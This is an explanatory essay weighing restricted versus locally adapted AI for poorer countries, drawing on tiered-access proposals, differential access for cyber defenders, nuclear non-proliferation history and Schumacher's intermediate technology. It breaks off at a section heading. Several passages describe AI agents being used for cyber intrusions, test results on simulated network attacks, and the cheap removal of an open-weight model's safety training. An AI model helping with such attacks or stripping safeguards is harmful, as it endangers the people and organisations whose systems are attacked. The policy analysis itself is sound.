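# Restricted but Locally Adapted AI for Poorer Countries, and the Record of Appropriate Technology and Tied Aid

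## What it means to give a country a restricted and adapted AI

A restricted and adapted AI is a system that its supplier has deliberately made less capable than the best it could provide, and that is fitted to the languages, laws and values of the country using it. Any country might receive one, but the debate is mostly about poorer countries, which here means those that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income. These countries are short of doctors, teachers and programmers, so they may have the most to gain from AI, but they have little bargaining power over what they get.

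Suppose a large AI company offers the health ministry of a lower-middle-income country a free language model. The model works in the country's main languages, including two that most commercial systems handle badly. It follows the ministry's clinical rules on which malaria drug to give first, when a nurse may prescribe, and when to send a patient to the district hospital. It lacks the company's strongest abilities in coding, biology and agent work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own using software tools). The company keeps those abilities for customers in other countries.

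A nurse in a rural clinic might never notice the difference, but the ministry's few programmers, who want to rebuild the patient-records system, would notice it on the first day. Staff at the national laboratory that tracks drug-resistant tuberculosis might too.

### Restriction, price, infrastructure and localization

Restriction means that the supplier could provide an ability and chooses not to. The simplest test is whether the company would sell the ministry the full model. If it would, the ministry faces a price gap, even if it could never afford the model. If the company would not sell the missing biology and coding abilities at any price, it is restricting them.

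Price gaps tend to shrink, at least for a fixed level of ability. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost roughly $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. (Suppliers bill by the token, a fragment of text.) But a ministry that waits for the price to fall always gets a level of ability that others had earlier. Wheeler (2026) warned in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap.

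Even if the company handed over everything, an infrastructure gap would remain. According to the World Bank, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024 and 68 percent had no consistent internet connection. Rural clinics depend on the same grid. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI. Clinics can also lack something as simple as suitable lighting. In Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, a Google Health tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images.

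Localization changes the model, whereas the other three are reasons for going without it. It covers language, knowledge, legal compliance and values. The case for it is easy to see in medicine. The World Bank describes a tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned, from rich countries' data, medical norms that suited Los Angeles better than Lagos. Language is a separate obstacle from poverty. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digitized text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Adegoke (2026) noted in *AI’s uncertain opportunity for Africa* that the absence of African languages from large models has become a major worry for the continent's policymakers.

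These categories overlap in practice. A small model that runs offline on a phone may be what a clinic without an internet connection needs, but a company may also supply that same model because it wants to withhold its large one. A model localized to comply with national law may refuse questions about abortion that the supplier's general model answers, and patients will experience that as a restriction even if the government calls it localization.

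### How a supplier makes a model weaker, or more local

The bluntest method is to withhold the strongest model from all accounts in the ministry's country. The company may supply an older or smaller one instead. A smaller model has fewer parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and is usually weaker in every area. The ministry then loses some clinical reasoning along with the coding ability the company meant to withhold.

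Filters are narrower. The company runs its strong model unchanged, but a second program screens each request, and often each answer, and blocks anything in a forbidden class, such as instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The nurse still has the model's full clinical ability. Borderline requests are hard to screen, because a laboratory technician who wants to culture tuberculosis for a resistance test may type much the same words as someone who intends harm.

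Usage limits cap how much the ministry can use the model in an hour or a day. They barely affect a nurse's short questions, but agent work can take hundreds of steps, so a tight enough limit prevents it without any change to the model.

The cheapest way to localize a model is with a standing instruction, which is text that the supplier or the ministry places ahead of every conversation. It might, for example, tell the model to recommend only drugs on the national list. Anyone who controls that text can change it in minutes. A somewhat more ambitious approach connects the model to a store of local documents, so that software fetches the relevant treatment guideline before the model answers. The city government of Buenos Aires did this with Boti, its WhatsApp assistant, to help residents through more than 1,300 official procedures, though Argentina, too, is richer than the countries at issue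 here.

In further training, engineers continue the model's training on local text or records, which changes its parameters. Some problems require this because a standing instruction can't fix them. For example, a model that learned mainly from Latin script splits text in other scripts into many more fragments, and the World Bank explains that meaning is lost as a result. Engineers can also use further training to restrict a model by teaching it to refuse certain requests.

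### Hosted access and open weights

Whether the ministry could undo any of this depends on where the model runs. With hosted access, the model runs on the company's servers and the ministry uses it over the internet, through an app or a programming interface. The company can tighten a filter, replace the model or end the service, and the ministry can do little except complain or stop using it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, which the ministry can download, modify and run on machines of its choosing. (The World Bank reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release things like the training data and code.) The download does not include the filters, caps and standing instructions on the company's servers. A company that wants a lasting restriction therefore has to build it into the weights, by publishing a smaller model, leaving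 some material out of the training data or training the model to refuse some requests. A competent team with the weights can often remove those refusals through further training.

Open weights would still not make the ministry self-sufficient. To run a model at scale, it would need either a domestic data center filled with foreign chips or rented space in a foreign data center. A downloaded model also stays as it was at release, and open successors may not follow. According to the World Bank, the open share of newly released notable models fell from a peak of 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. Plenty of open models remain, but the decline matters for a ministry that plans to build on them for a decade.

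### A mostly constructed case

The ministry's offer is a mostly hypothetical case because it combines restriction by country with localization. Both exist, but they have usually come in separate programmes, run by different people for different reasons.

The clearest restrictions have come from the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion capped exports of AI computing power to most countries. Harithas (2025) expected the better-funded countries in the framework's middle tier to resent being "deliberately kept a generation behind the frontier". The US government has since rescinded the framework, but its export directive of June 2026 covered models themselves. Neither measure addressed local languages or local law.

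Most localization has come from companies looking for users and regional developers who want models that understand them. OpenAI, for example, has a localization policy. The World Bank reports that developers in Southeast Asia released 35 language models for their region between 2020 and 2024. India's Sarvam AI builds models for Indian languages, and Lelapa AI trained its InkubaLM model in five African languages. These regional models are generally weaker than frontier models because their makers have far less money and computing power, not because a supplier decided that their users should have less.

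The closest existing equivalent to the ministry's package may have come about without anyone designing it. Google keeps the weights of Gemini, its strongest line of models, private and publishes those of Gemma, a smaller related line. A ministry that trains Gemma on local records ends up with a weaker, localized model, much as in the example. This is not restriction by country, because Google offers the same Gemma weights to a hospital in Boston. But deliberately combining local adaptation with restriction by country would take no new technology, which is a good reason to think the case through before it becomes common.

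### Who makes the models, and who uses them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The World Bank uses a rougher measure, counting any model that ranked among the top ten in training computing power when it was released. By that measure, developers in the United States account for 71.3 percent of all frontier models, those in the United Kingdom for 7.0 percent, and those in China and Canada for 4.7 percent each. Because the count covers the field's whole history, it shows where frontier models have been developed over time better than it shows who leads this year. China's share of all AI models, frontier or not, is 24 percent.

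Computing capacity is at least as unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) used customs records to put the American share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, including those in Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The World Bank expected these five companies to invest more than $750 billion in 2026, compared with Bangladesh's GDP of about $458 billion in 2025.

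AI use has spread much more widely than AI production, but it also follows income. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. The gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), and Microsoft attributed the gap to unequal internet access, digital skills and electricity.

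The southern average probably flatters the poorer countries, since it takes in middle-income countries that are a good deal richer. The World Bank's breakdown by income is older but sharper:

| Country income group | Share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

Even these figures leave out people who are not online, who number 2.2 billion worldwide according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). Totals can also mislead when they are not adjusted for population. Middle-income countries produced more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), but the leaders were Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, which have very large populations.

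Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern income explains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a country with 1 percent more GDP per person tends to have 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed the company's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries. If Strauss is right, skills, language and policy may matter more in those countries than Anthropic's figure suggests. Restriction by country can explain little of the gap in the table, because OpenAI offered ChatGPT in most poorer countries throughout, so any new restriction would add to a gap that is already wide.

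### Four positions and five questions

Some people would advise the company to withhold dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, wherever it cannot be confident who will use them. Others, in a tradition that goes back to the economist E. F. Schumacher, would advise it to supply technology that fits the clinic's staff, budget and power supply, even if something stronger exists. A third group thinks everyone should get the best version, since a sick child needs a correct diagnosis as much in a poor country as in a rich one. A fourth thinks countries should control their own systems, alone or with their neighbours, and stop relying on what foreign companies choose to offer.

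Current writing on AI and development more often contains parts of these positions than any one of them in full. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, comes close to Schumacher in the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), arguing that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. This claim about need does not justify withholding large models from them. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how AI is built and governed, which is the grievance behind national control. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, challenges that remedy because public debts leave many governments little room for costly AI industrial policies.

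Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that the ministry would want answered before it signed. The first is whether withholding an ability from a whole country prevents much harm, given that a determined attacker may find it elsewhere. The second is how much ordinary users lose; the nurse might lose nothing, but the programmers would lose a great deal. The third is whether technology that outsiders simplify for poor people has served them, or has mainly suited the outsiders' idea of what poor people need. The fourth is whether a free model would make the ministry dependent, meaning that the company could harm it by changing or ending supply and the ministry could not replace the model at a bearable cost. The fifth is whether a restricted model would deepen that dependence, which it might do if the missing coding and agent abilities are the ones local engineers would need to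 build a substitute.

The last question is who should write the rules for how the model handles contraception, traditional medicine or a patient who criticizes the government. This is a moral question that better data will not settle, and the company, the ministry and the patients may each think they have the right to decide.

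## The argument for withholding some capabilities by country

People who would withhold a frontier model's strongest coding and biology abilities from the health ministry are usually worried about a small number of other users, not its nurses. They mostly cite cyberattacks because the evidence for those is best. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

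Much of the public evidence about that campaign comes from Anthropic, but government tests support the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute has models attack a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. By July 2026 the strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, were succeeding six or seven times in ten. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is most worrying for organizations that can't afford much defence.

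Such harm crosses borders, since an attacker can lock the files of a hospital on another continent and demand payment. In 2022 a campaign of these ransomware attacks led Costa Rica, which is richer than the countries at issue here, to declare a national emergency. A state that polices misuse badly therefore endangers other states as well as its own people.

To control misuse, a developer needs some power over users. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, investigate abuse and close accounts. The developer has no such power over people who use downloaded copies, and the filters don't cover those copies either. Researchers have also removed one large open-weight model's safety training with less than $200 of computing.

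Some of these powers also depend on a capable state. A company can close a suspicious account, but it needs trustworthy identity documents to know who opened it, and police and courts to deal with that person. States differ widely in how well they provide these. Supporters therefore conclude that a country should get a weaker model at first, and the dangerous abilities once it can find and stop the people who misuse them.

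For hosted models, the least convincing step in the argument is the one about weak policing by states. The company does most of the monitoring itself, and it can monitor a user in Lusaka in much the same way as one in London. Weak policing matters far more for weights and chips, which leave the supplier's control.

### Tiers without countries

Toh and Jain give the fullest recent version of the idea that access should narrow as capability rises. They sort AI systems into three tiers:

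| Tier | Intended users | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Open to anyone, even anonymously, with published weights |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and usage records, which tighten as capability rises |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organizations with a legitimate need | Hosted or contractual access with full logging, which the operator can revoke; no public weights |

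Four measures decide where a system belongs. They are its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the field in which people use it, and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Each measure points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest one:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. A second rule caps the breadth of access, X, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously):

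X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The cap B never rises as capability, autonomy or the seriousness of the field increases, and it never falls as demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability above which Toh and Jain think nobody should build a system. They put no numbers on B, so the formula states a principle, but a regulator can't use it to decide what to do with a particular model.

The autonomy scale runs from 0 to 4 and would matter a good deal to the ministry. A clinical assistant that only answers a nurse's questions scores 0. An agent that worked for days on the patient-records system and had authority to change it would score 3, which pushes it toward the top tier even if the underlying model is unremarkable. The ministry would then need to qualify as a vetted organization for the programmers to use the agent.

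The four measures do not include nationality, whereas the Biden administration's diffusion framework sorted countries into tiers. A hospital in Malawi and a hospital in Scotland would apply on the same terms. But a user's country could still affect access because of how the scheme would be run. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes, or similar independent bodies, to assign the tiers and manage access to them, with an international organization setting common standards. A country without such a body might have nobody to vet its hospitals, and its users could end up in the bottom tier by default.

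The proposal also has drawbacks that its designers admit. Restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. Model weights leak, and some developers will publish theirs regardless, so Toh and Jain expect at most that uncontrolled copies will become rarer and more expensive.

### Giving defenders a head start

Withholding a tool from attackers is of limited use if the people they attack can't get it either. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues (2025) complain that developers usually decide whether to release a cyber capability by considering how criminals might use it, without considering which defenders could use it safely. Attackers may get something similar anyway, from open-weight models, theft or their own development. Defenders who obeyed the rules would then have older tools than their attackers.

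Their alternative, differential access, deliberately gives defenders an advantage. The developer makes low-risk abilities widely available and encourages defenders to adopt them. For riskier abilities, it checks who the users are and controls which functions each can use. It limits the most dangerous abilities to a few chosen defenders or, in the most extreme case, to itself and governments.

Developers would choose which defenders get the tool by how securely they can handle it and how much other people depend on them. This is a sensible way to use a scarce and risky tool, and it favours large software companies, whose repairs protect millions of customers. But it suits the ministry badly, because a national health service with few programmers and old computers would struggle to show that it could keep a powerful hacking tool safe, however much its patients depend on it. Ee and colleagues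 treat such organizations as a separate group, important but immature. In one of their example schemes, which could reach this group, a government or other trusted operator would keep the strong system to itself, test other organizations' defences at their request and tell them what to repair.

There is now some evidence that giving defenders early access works, at least for large companies. Mosk studied Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected American firms early use of Mythos Preview for defensive work. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model, these firms more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed. Attackers did not exploit more of the firms' flaws as a result. Anthropic chose the participants, all large firms with their own security teams, so the ministry can't use the finding to estimate how much it would have gained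 from the same tool.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have offered a dangerous technology on conditions before, and supporters of AI controls often cite the precedent. In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency. The agency would use it for farming, medicine and electricity supply, especially in the "power-starved areas of the world". He said that nuclear knowledge would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them.

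In 1968 the offer became part of a formal exchange. Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept checks ("safeguards") by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that they are not diverting material to bombs. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and requires parties that can help them develop it to provide that help, with particular regard to developing areas. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate toward disarmament.

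Recipients did get equipment. Eisenhower's speech led to hundreds of research reactors, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne-Led Effort Shrinks Global Nuclear Weapons Risk* (2022). Matos (1994), in *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories Containing HEU and LEU*, counted fuel of American origin from 104 of them in 41 countries. Research reactors supply neutrons for experiments and isotopes for medicine but no electricity for a grid, so this part of the programme did little for places short of power. Civilian help continues, and the IAEA's *Annual Report 2024* lists Rays of Hope, which supports cancer care, among the agency's main initiatives.

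The gifts also left recipients with hazardous material to look after. Many of the reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Visualizing Energy's *Where are the world's nuclear research reactors?* explains that operators often stored their spent fuel on site, and that countries with little or no nuclear power industry often lacked the means to manage it. Governments spent decades cleaning up, and World Nuclear News's *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports the removal of almost 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium, including material from Ghana, and the conversion of 71 reactors to safer fuel since 1978.

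India shows how the exchange could fail for the suppliers. In 1955 Canada agreed to provide a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed. The reactor started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum. Abraham and Ramana note that India had promised Canada to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". India made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. On 18 May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using a device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

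The wording of the promise was only part of the problem. India had insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions, and the agreement with Canada contained minimal safeguards, according to the National Security Archive. The United States did object, and a diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), records that Washington had reminded India of its position in 1970. But the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes an official American review that found intelligence reporting on the subject had fallen off in the 20 months before the test.

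Canada then stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union took its place. A supplier's threat to cut off a customer for misconduct is less effective when a rival is willing to take over.

This episode supports the case for conditions on dangerous technology, since a promise without inspection gave almost no protection. It is weaker evidence against the NPT's exchange, because India had refused to sign the treaty. The comparison with AI also depends on what the supplier hands over, since a company can switch off a model it hosts, while Canada could not shut down CIRUS remotely.

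The older complaint about the nuclear regime is that it is unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no country could join that group later, however responsibly it behaved. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which made the division permanent while the promised disarmament remained unfinished.

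Some governments say that even the civilian half of the bargain has shrunk. In May 2026 Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna objected that a group of states had hampered peaceful nuclear activities or attached irrelevant conditions to them. Iran has an interest in making this complaint, given the long dispute over its own nuclear programme, but the treaty is ambiguous on this point. Article IV protects peaceful use, and the technology that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. States with the technology have usually had more influence than states that want it over deciding which civilian activities are too close to a weapon.

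The same ambiguity is sharper in AI, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. The export controls that the United States placed on strong encryption in the 1990s are a less encouraging precedent. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that open-weight models present a similar problem, since anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

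### An agency that would control and share

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to avoid that problem by controlling the chips. Training a frontier model has required huge, expensive and visible data centers, and only a few companies can make the equipment that produces the best chips. The controls would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so they would not affect phones or ordinary office computers.

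The plan has four parts. Governments would first regulate the largest domestic training runs through risk assessments, security rules and independent tests. An International AI Agency would then make these national rules consistent and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also have a duty to spread the technology's benefits, which it could do by training people, building computing capacity and running joint projects for the public good. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

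For a poorer country, the most attractive feature is that an excluded state can qualify later. Members judge a state by whether it has adequate rules and keeps them, and they can reassess one that comes into compliance. This is an improvement on a fixed cutoff date in 1967. It also fits the security argument better than a permanent list of countries would, because that argument was always about the ability to control misuse.

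But the plan is far more detailed on control than on sharing. Belfield's five phases for building the agency cover testing, cooperation between safety institutes, common standards, monitoring and inspections, but none covers delivering benefits. The most concrete ideas for sharing benefits come from a French government commission, which had proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. A health ministry could reasonably ask for that money to be included in the same agreement as the inspections.

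The founding members would also be rich. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to participate actively in the chip agreement, and Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to begin as a group of American allies than to include China, so poorer countries would get rules that others had written. Belfield concedes that critics may call the agreement an unfair divide, as they do the NPT, but answers that chip controls already exist and that a route out of them is better than none. This is a fair reply to countries the controls already affect, but less persuasive to a country that would face a new certification requirement because of them.

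The whole argument also assumes that frontier capability will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal. Toh and Jain, writing two years later, already treat training computation as a rough guide whose link to capability changes as algorithms become more efficient.

### How well nationality predicts misuse

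Even someone who accepts all the security premises can doubt that restrictions should be set by country. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million, everywhere, would misuse a strong coding model. Excluding a country with twenty million users would stop at most twenty people from misusing it and turn away all the others. Supporters can answer that stopping twenty people is worthwhile if one of them could cause an epidemic. But the exclusion has to work on those twenty, who have the strongest reason to get around it.

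In the best-known case, a country restriction did not keep the model from being misused. Anthropic did not offer its services in China, but the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which the company linked to the Chinese state, still used its model. Blunt country rules can also cut off people they were not meant to exclude. When the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not separate its users by nationality in time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

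Determined attackers can also turn to other models. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which is well behind the best closed models but no longer zero. According to Mosk, the UK institute has judged two other leading Chinese models to be about four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. Withholding a cyber ability from a country therefore seems to delay attackers by months, perhaps only a few. That delay can be valuable if somebody uses it to repair software, but it is a poor reason to keep a country on a lower tier permanently.

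Withholding a capability also leaves the excluded country's own defenders without it. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow the term "trailing edge" from research on organizations with old systems and small budgets that face stronger attackers and cannot use AI to defend themselves. A whole country can end up in this position because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision. This undermines part of the security argument for withholding. If weak states are dangerous because attackers can operate in and through them, then leaving their hospitals and ministries easier to break into makes everyone less safe.

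How much the ministry would lose today is less certain. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski think that a country with little money will get more protection from fixing these than from training its own models. They describe losing frontier access as mainly a future danger. For now, a ministry with three programmers may benefit more from hiring a fourth than from having the best model, though a good model could make those three considerably more productive.

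### Narrower restrictions

Supporters of withholding can answer these objections in several ways, most of which involve giving up the country as the main criterion. A supplier could restrict by user, as Toh and Jain propose for their upper tiers, so that the ministry would be judged on its own record. Its programmers would identify themselves, accept logging and get the coding agent, while an anonymous account in the same city would not. Such checks cost money, and Ee and colleagues warn that managed access is administratively and technically complex. The burden would fall hardest on small organizations unless they had help.

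Restricting by function would mean blocking the development of working attacks while leaving the ministry access to the model's other capabilities. Borderline requests are again difficult, because security staff may need to confirm that a flaw is real before they can persuade anyone to repair it.

A supplier can also share the fixes while withholding the tool. Mosk looked at four organizations that distribute versions of the free Linux operating system and whose security teams had no access to Mythos Preview. They passed on fixes for flaws in the participating firms' software as quickly as before, with a median of one day. A clinic that uses common software could therefore benefit without access to the model. But somebody at the clinic still has to install the update, and Mosk could not observe that step. Large American firms are also not looking for flaws in a patient-records system that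 the ministry wrote itself, so the ministry would need either the tool or the kind of testing service that Ee and colleagues describe.

Governments that restrict models could make the remaining uncertainty easier to manage. Woodward and Rogoyski want them to publish their criteria and to preserve access for allied states' cyber agencies and incident responders even when they cut off the general public. There is no good reason to limit that protection to allies, since a poorer country with no alliance may need an emergency exemption most and be least able to negotiate one.

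An end date would do the most to ease the fear of permanent division. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it, and that conference extended it indefinitely. An AI restriction with only a review date may also become permanent. A stronger rule would end the restriction automatically unless the supplier or government showed, with current tests, that releasing the capability would still add a serious danger. For cyber capabilities, the end date might be only months away, given how quickly open-weight models have gained similar capabilities.

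A few months' head start may achieve little in biology, because vaccines and hospital capacity take much longer to provide than a software repair, which a company can send around the world in a day. That is a reason to restrict the most dangerous biological abilities for longer and to be cautious about promising a date for lifting the restrictions, but it doesn't require a rule against whole countries. The national tuberculosis laboratory could apply as a vetted user, show that it handles its samples safely and knows who uses its accounts, and get the help it needs with drug resistance.

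## The argument for simpler technology that fits local conditions

A supplier that isn't worried about misuse might still offer the health ministry a weaker model, arguing that it would suit a rural clinic better than the strongest one. This argument goes back to E. F. Schumacher, a German-born economist who worked for twenty years at Britain's National Coal Board. *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’* (Leonard, 2022) describes how Schumacher defended coal and helped to mechanize the mines at work, while arguing in his own time that poor countries should not copy the heavy machinery of rich ones.

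He came to this view largely through his work in Asia. In 1955 he spent three months in Burma assessing a development plan by American consultants, and he was horrified by what it implied for a Buddhist society. At a conference in Poona in 1961 he complained that planners expected people to jump from the bullock cart to the jet engine, although the West had taken centuries to make that change. He returned to India in 1962 to advise its Planning Commission for six weeks, and in 1964 he presented "intermediate technology" to development economists at Cambridge.

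Gandhi influenced all of these ideas. Leonard notes that Schumacher spent time with Gandhi's disciple Vinoba Bhave on the 1962 visit. From Gandhi he took the contrast between mass production, which needs a lot of capital and few workers, and production by the masses, which starts from the labor and skills villagers already have. He wanted to give those villagers better tools and, as an economist, to know what the tools would cost.

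### The cost of a workplace

In *Small is Beautiful*, Schumacher (1973) classified technologies by the cost of equipment per job. Using symbolic figures, he called a poor country's traditional tools a £1 technology and the modern factory a £1,000 technology. He wanted a £100 technology that would be far more productive than the traditional tools and far cheaper than the factory.

His reason was that people have to be able to save up for their equipment. He estimated that equipping a worker in a rich country cost about a year of that worker's pay, so someone who saved a month's pay every year could own a workplace after twelve years. If the equipment cost ten years' pay, someone saving at the same rate would need 120 years. A donor could pay for a few £1,000 workplaces in a poor district, but local people could never save enough to add more.

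The few factories that did arrive could destroy traditional jobs faster than they created modern ones. Schumacher therefore wanted millions of new workplaces in the villages and small towns where most people lived. These workplaces had to be cheap, use simple methods, rely mainly on local materials, and sell mainly to local buyers.

He once visited a textile mill in Africa whose manager was proud that it was as automated as any in the world. The mill imported its machines, its senior managers and its maintenance staff. It even imported its fibre, since the local cotton was too short for top-quality yarn. Simpler equipment would have avoided much of this dependence, because local people could have understood and repaired it.

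Early critics told Schumacher that he was trying to withhold the best from poor countries, a complaint the economist Arghiri Emmanuel later developed into a full theory. Schumacher answered that the complaint came from people who were not in need themselves, whereas the poorest had neither the best nor the second best. His answer is good if equipping a few people with the best leaves nothing for everyone else, as it did with factories, but much weaker if everyone can have the best at once.

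### Two ways to invest a million dollars

Many economists of the time had a different objection. Suppose a country has $1,000,000 to invest and workers earn $600 a year. Method A uses expensive machines and method B uses cheap ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment per job | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Output per worker | $5,000 | $800 |
| Jobs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total output | $500,000 | $800,000 |
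| Wages | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Surplus after wages | $440,000 | $200,000 |

Method B employs ten times as many people and produces 60 percent more, so Schumacher would have chosen it. He would probably have chosen it even if it had produced somewhat less, because he thought an unemployed person's first need was to start work of some kind.

Economists who cared most about growth looked at the surplus. Suppose workers spend all their wages, and the state or the factory owner reinvests everything left over in the same method. Capital then grows by 44 percent a year under A and by 20 percent under B. After three years A produces more than B, and after thirteen years it also employs more people. No real economy grows that fast, and the example ignores worn-out machines and falling prices, but it shows why someone who wanted jobs might choose the method that employs fewer people at first.

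The British economist Maurice Dobb made this case for planned economies. Galenson and Leibenstein (1955), in *Investment Criteria, Productivity, and Economic Development*, arrived at much the same rule, which ranks machines by the surplus they yield for each dollar they cost:

r = (p − ew) / c

Here p is the output of one machine, e the number of workers it needs, w the wage and c the machine's cost. With one worker per machine, r is 0.44 for method A and 0.20 for method B. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, Amartya Sen, partly following Dobb, also formulated a rule of choosing the largest surplus to grow fastest.

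Sen later showed how much depended on a value judgement that the rival schools seldom stated. In a survey for UNIDO (1967), the UN's industrial development agency, Sen supposed that a planner maximizes

V = Q + λS

where Q is total output, S is the part of it that the country saves, and λ is the extra value of a dollar saved over a dollar spent. Method A then scores 500,000 + 440,000λ and method B scores 800,000 + 200,000λ. A wins if λ is above 1.25, which means that the planner thinks a dollar of saving is worth more than $2.25 of consumption today.

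Economists such as W. Arthur Lewis implicitly set λ at zero. They reasoned that in a country with many idle workers, society gives up nothing by hiring one more, which favours B. Dobb, Galenson and Leibenstein cared only about growth, which amounts to making λ very large and favours A. Sen thought a country had reason to prefer saving to consumption only if something kept it from saving as much as it should.

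A government with good tax collectors could avoid part of the dilemma by choosing method B and taxing its larger output. To match A's investment, it would have to take $240,000 of the $600,000 in wages, or 40 percent of the pay of very poor people. This helps to explain why planners worried about who received the income in the first place.

Schumacher disagreed with the growth economists about facts as well as values. He had seen modern equipment standing idle in rural areas for lack of materials, transport or competent managers. If method A ran at half capacity and still paid all its workers, its surplus would fall to $190,000, slightly less than B's. He also expected, though with less evidence, that people with work would become more skilled and start building up their own capital, so that B would improve over time.

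His own case also had a factual weakness, because a method as good as B may not exist. Kaplinsky (2009), in *Schumacher Meets Schumpeter*, traces this objection to the economist Richard Eckaus, who argued in 1955 that only a few efficient techniques are available at any one time. Most of them used a lot of capital, because their inventors worked in Europe and North America, where labour was expensive. Older methods could waste capital as well as labour. If method B yielded only $450 per worker, its workforce would produce less than A's despite being ten times as large, and the output would not cover the wages.

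### Why inventions suit the places they come from

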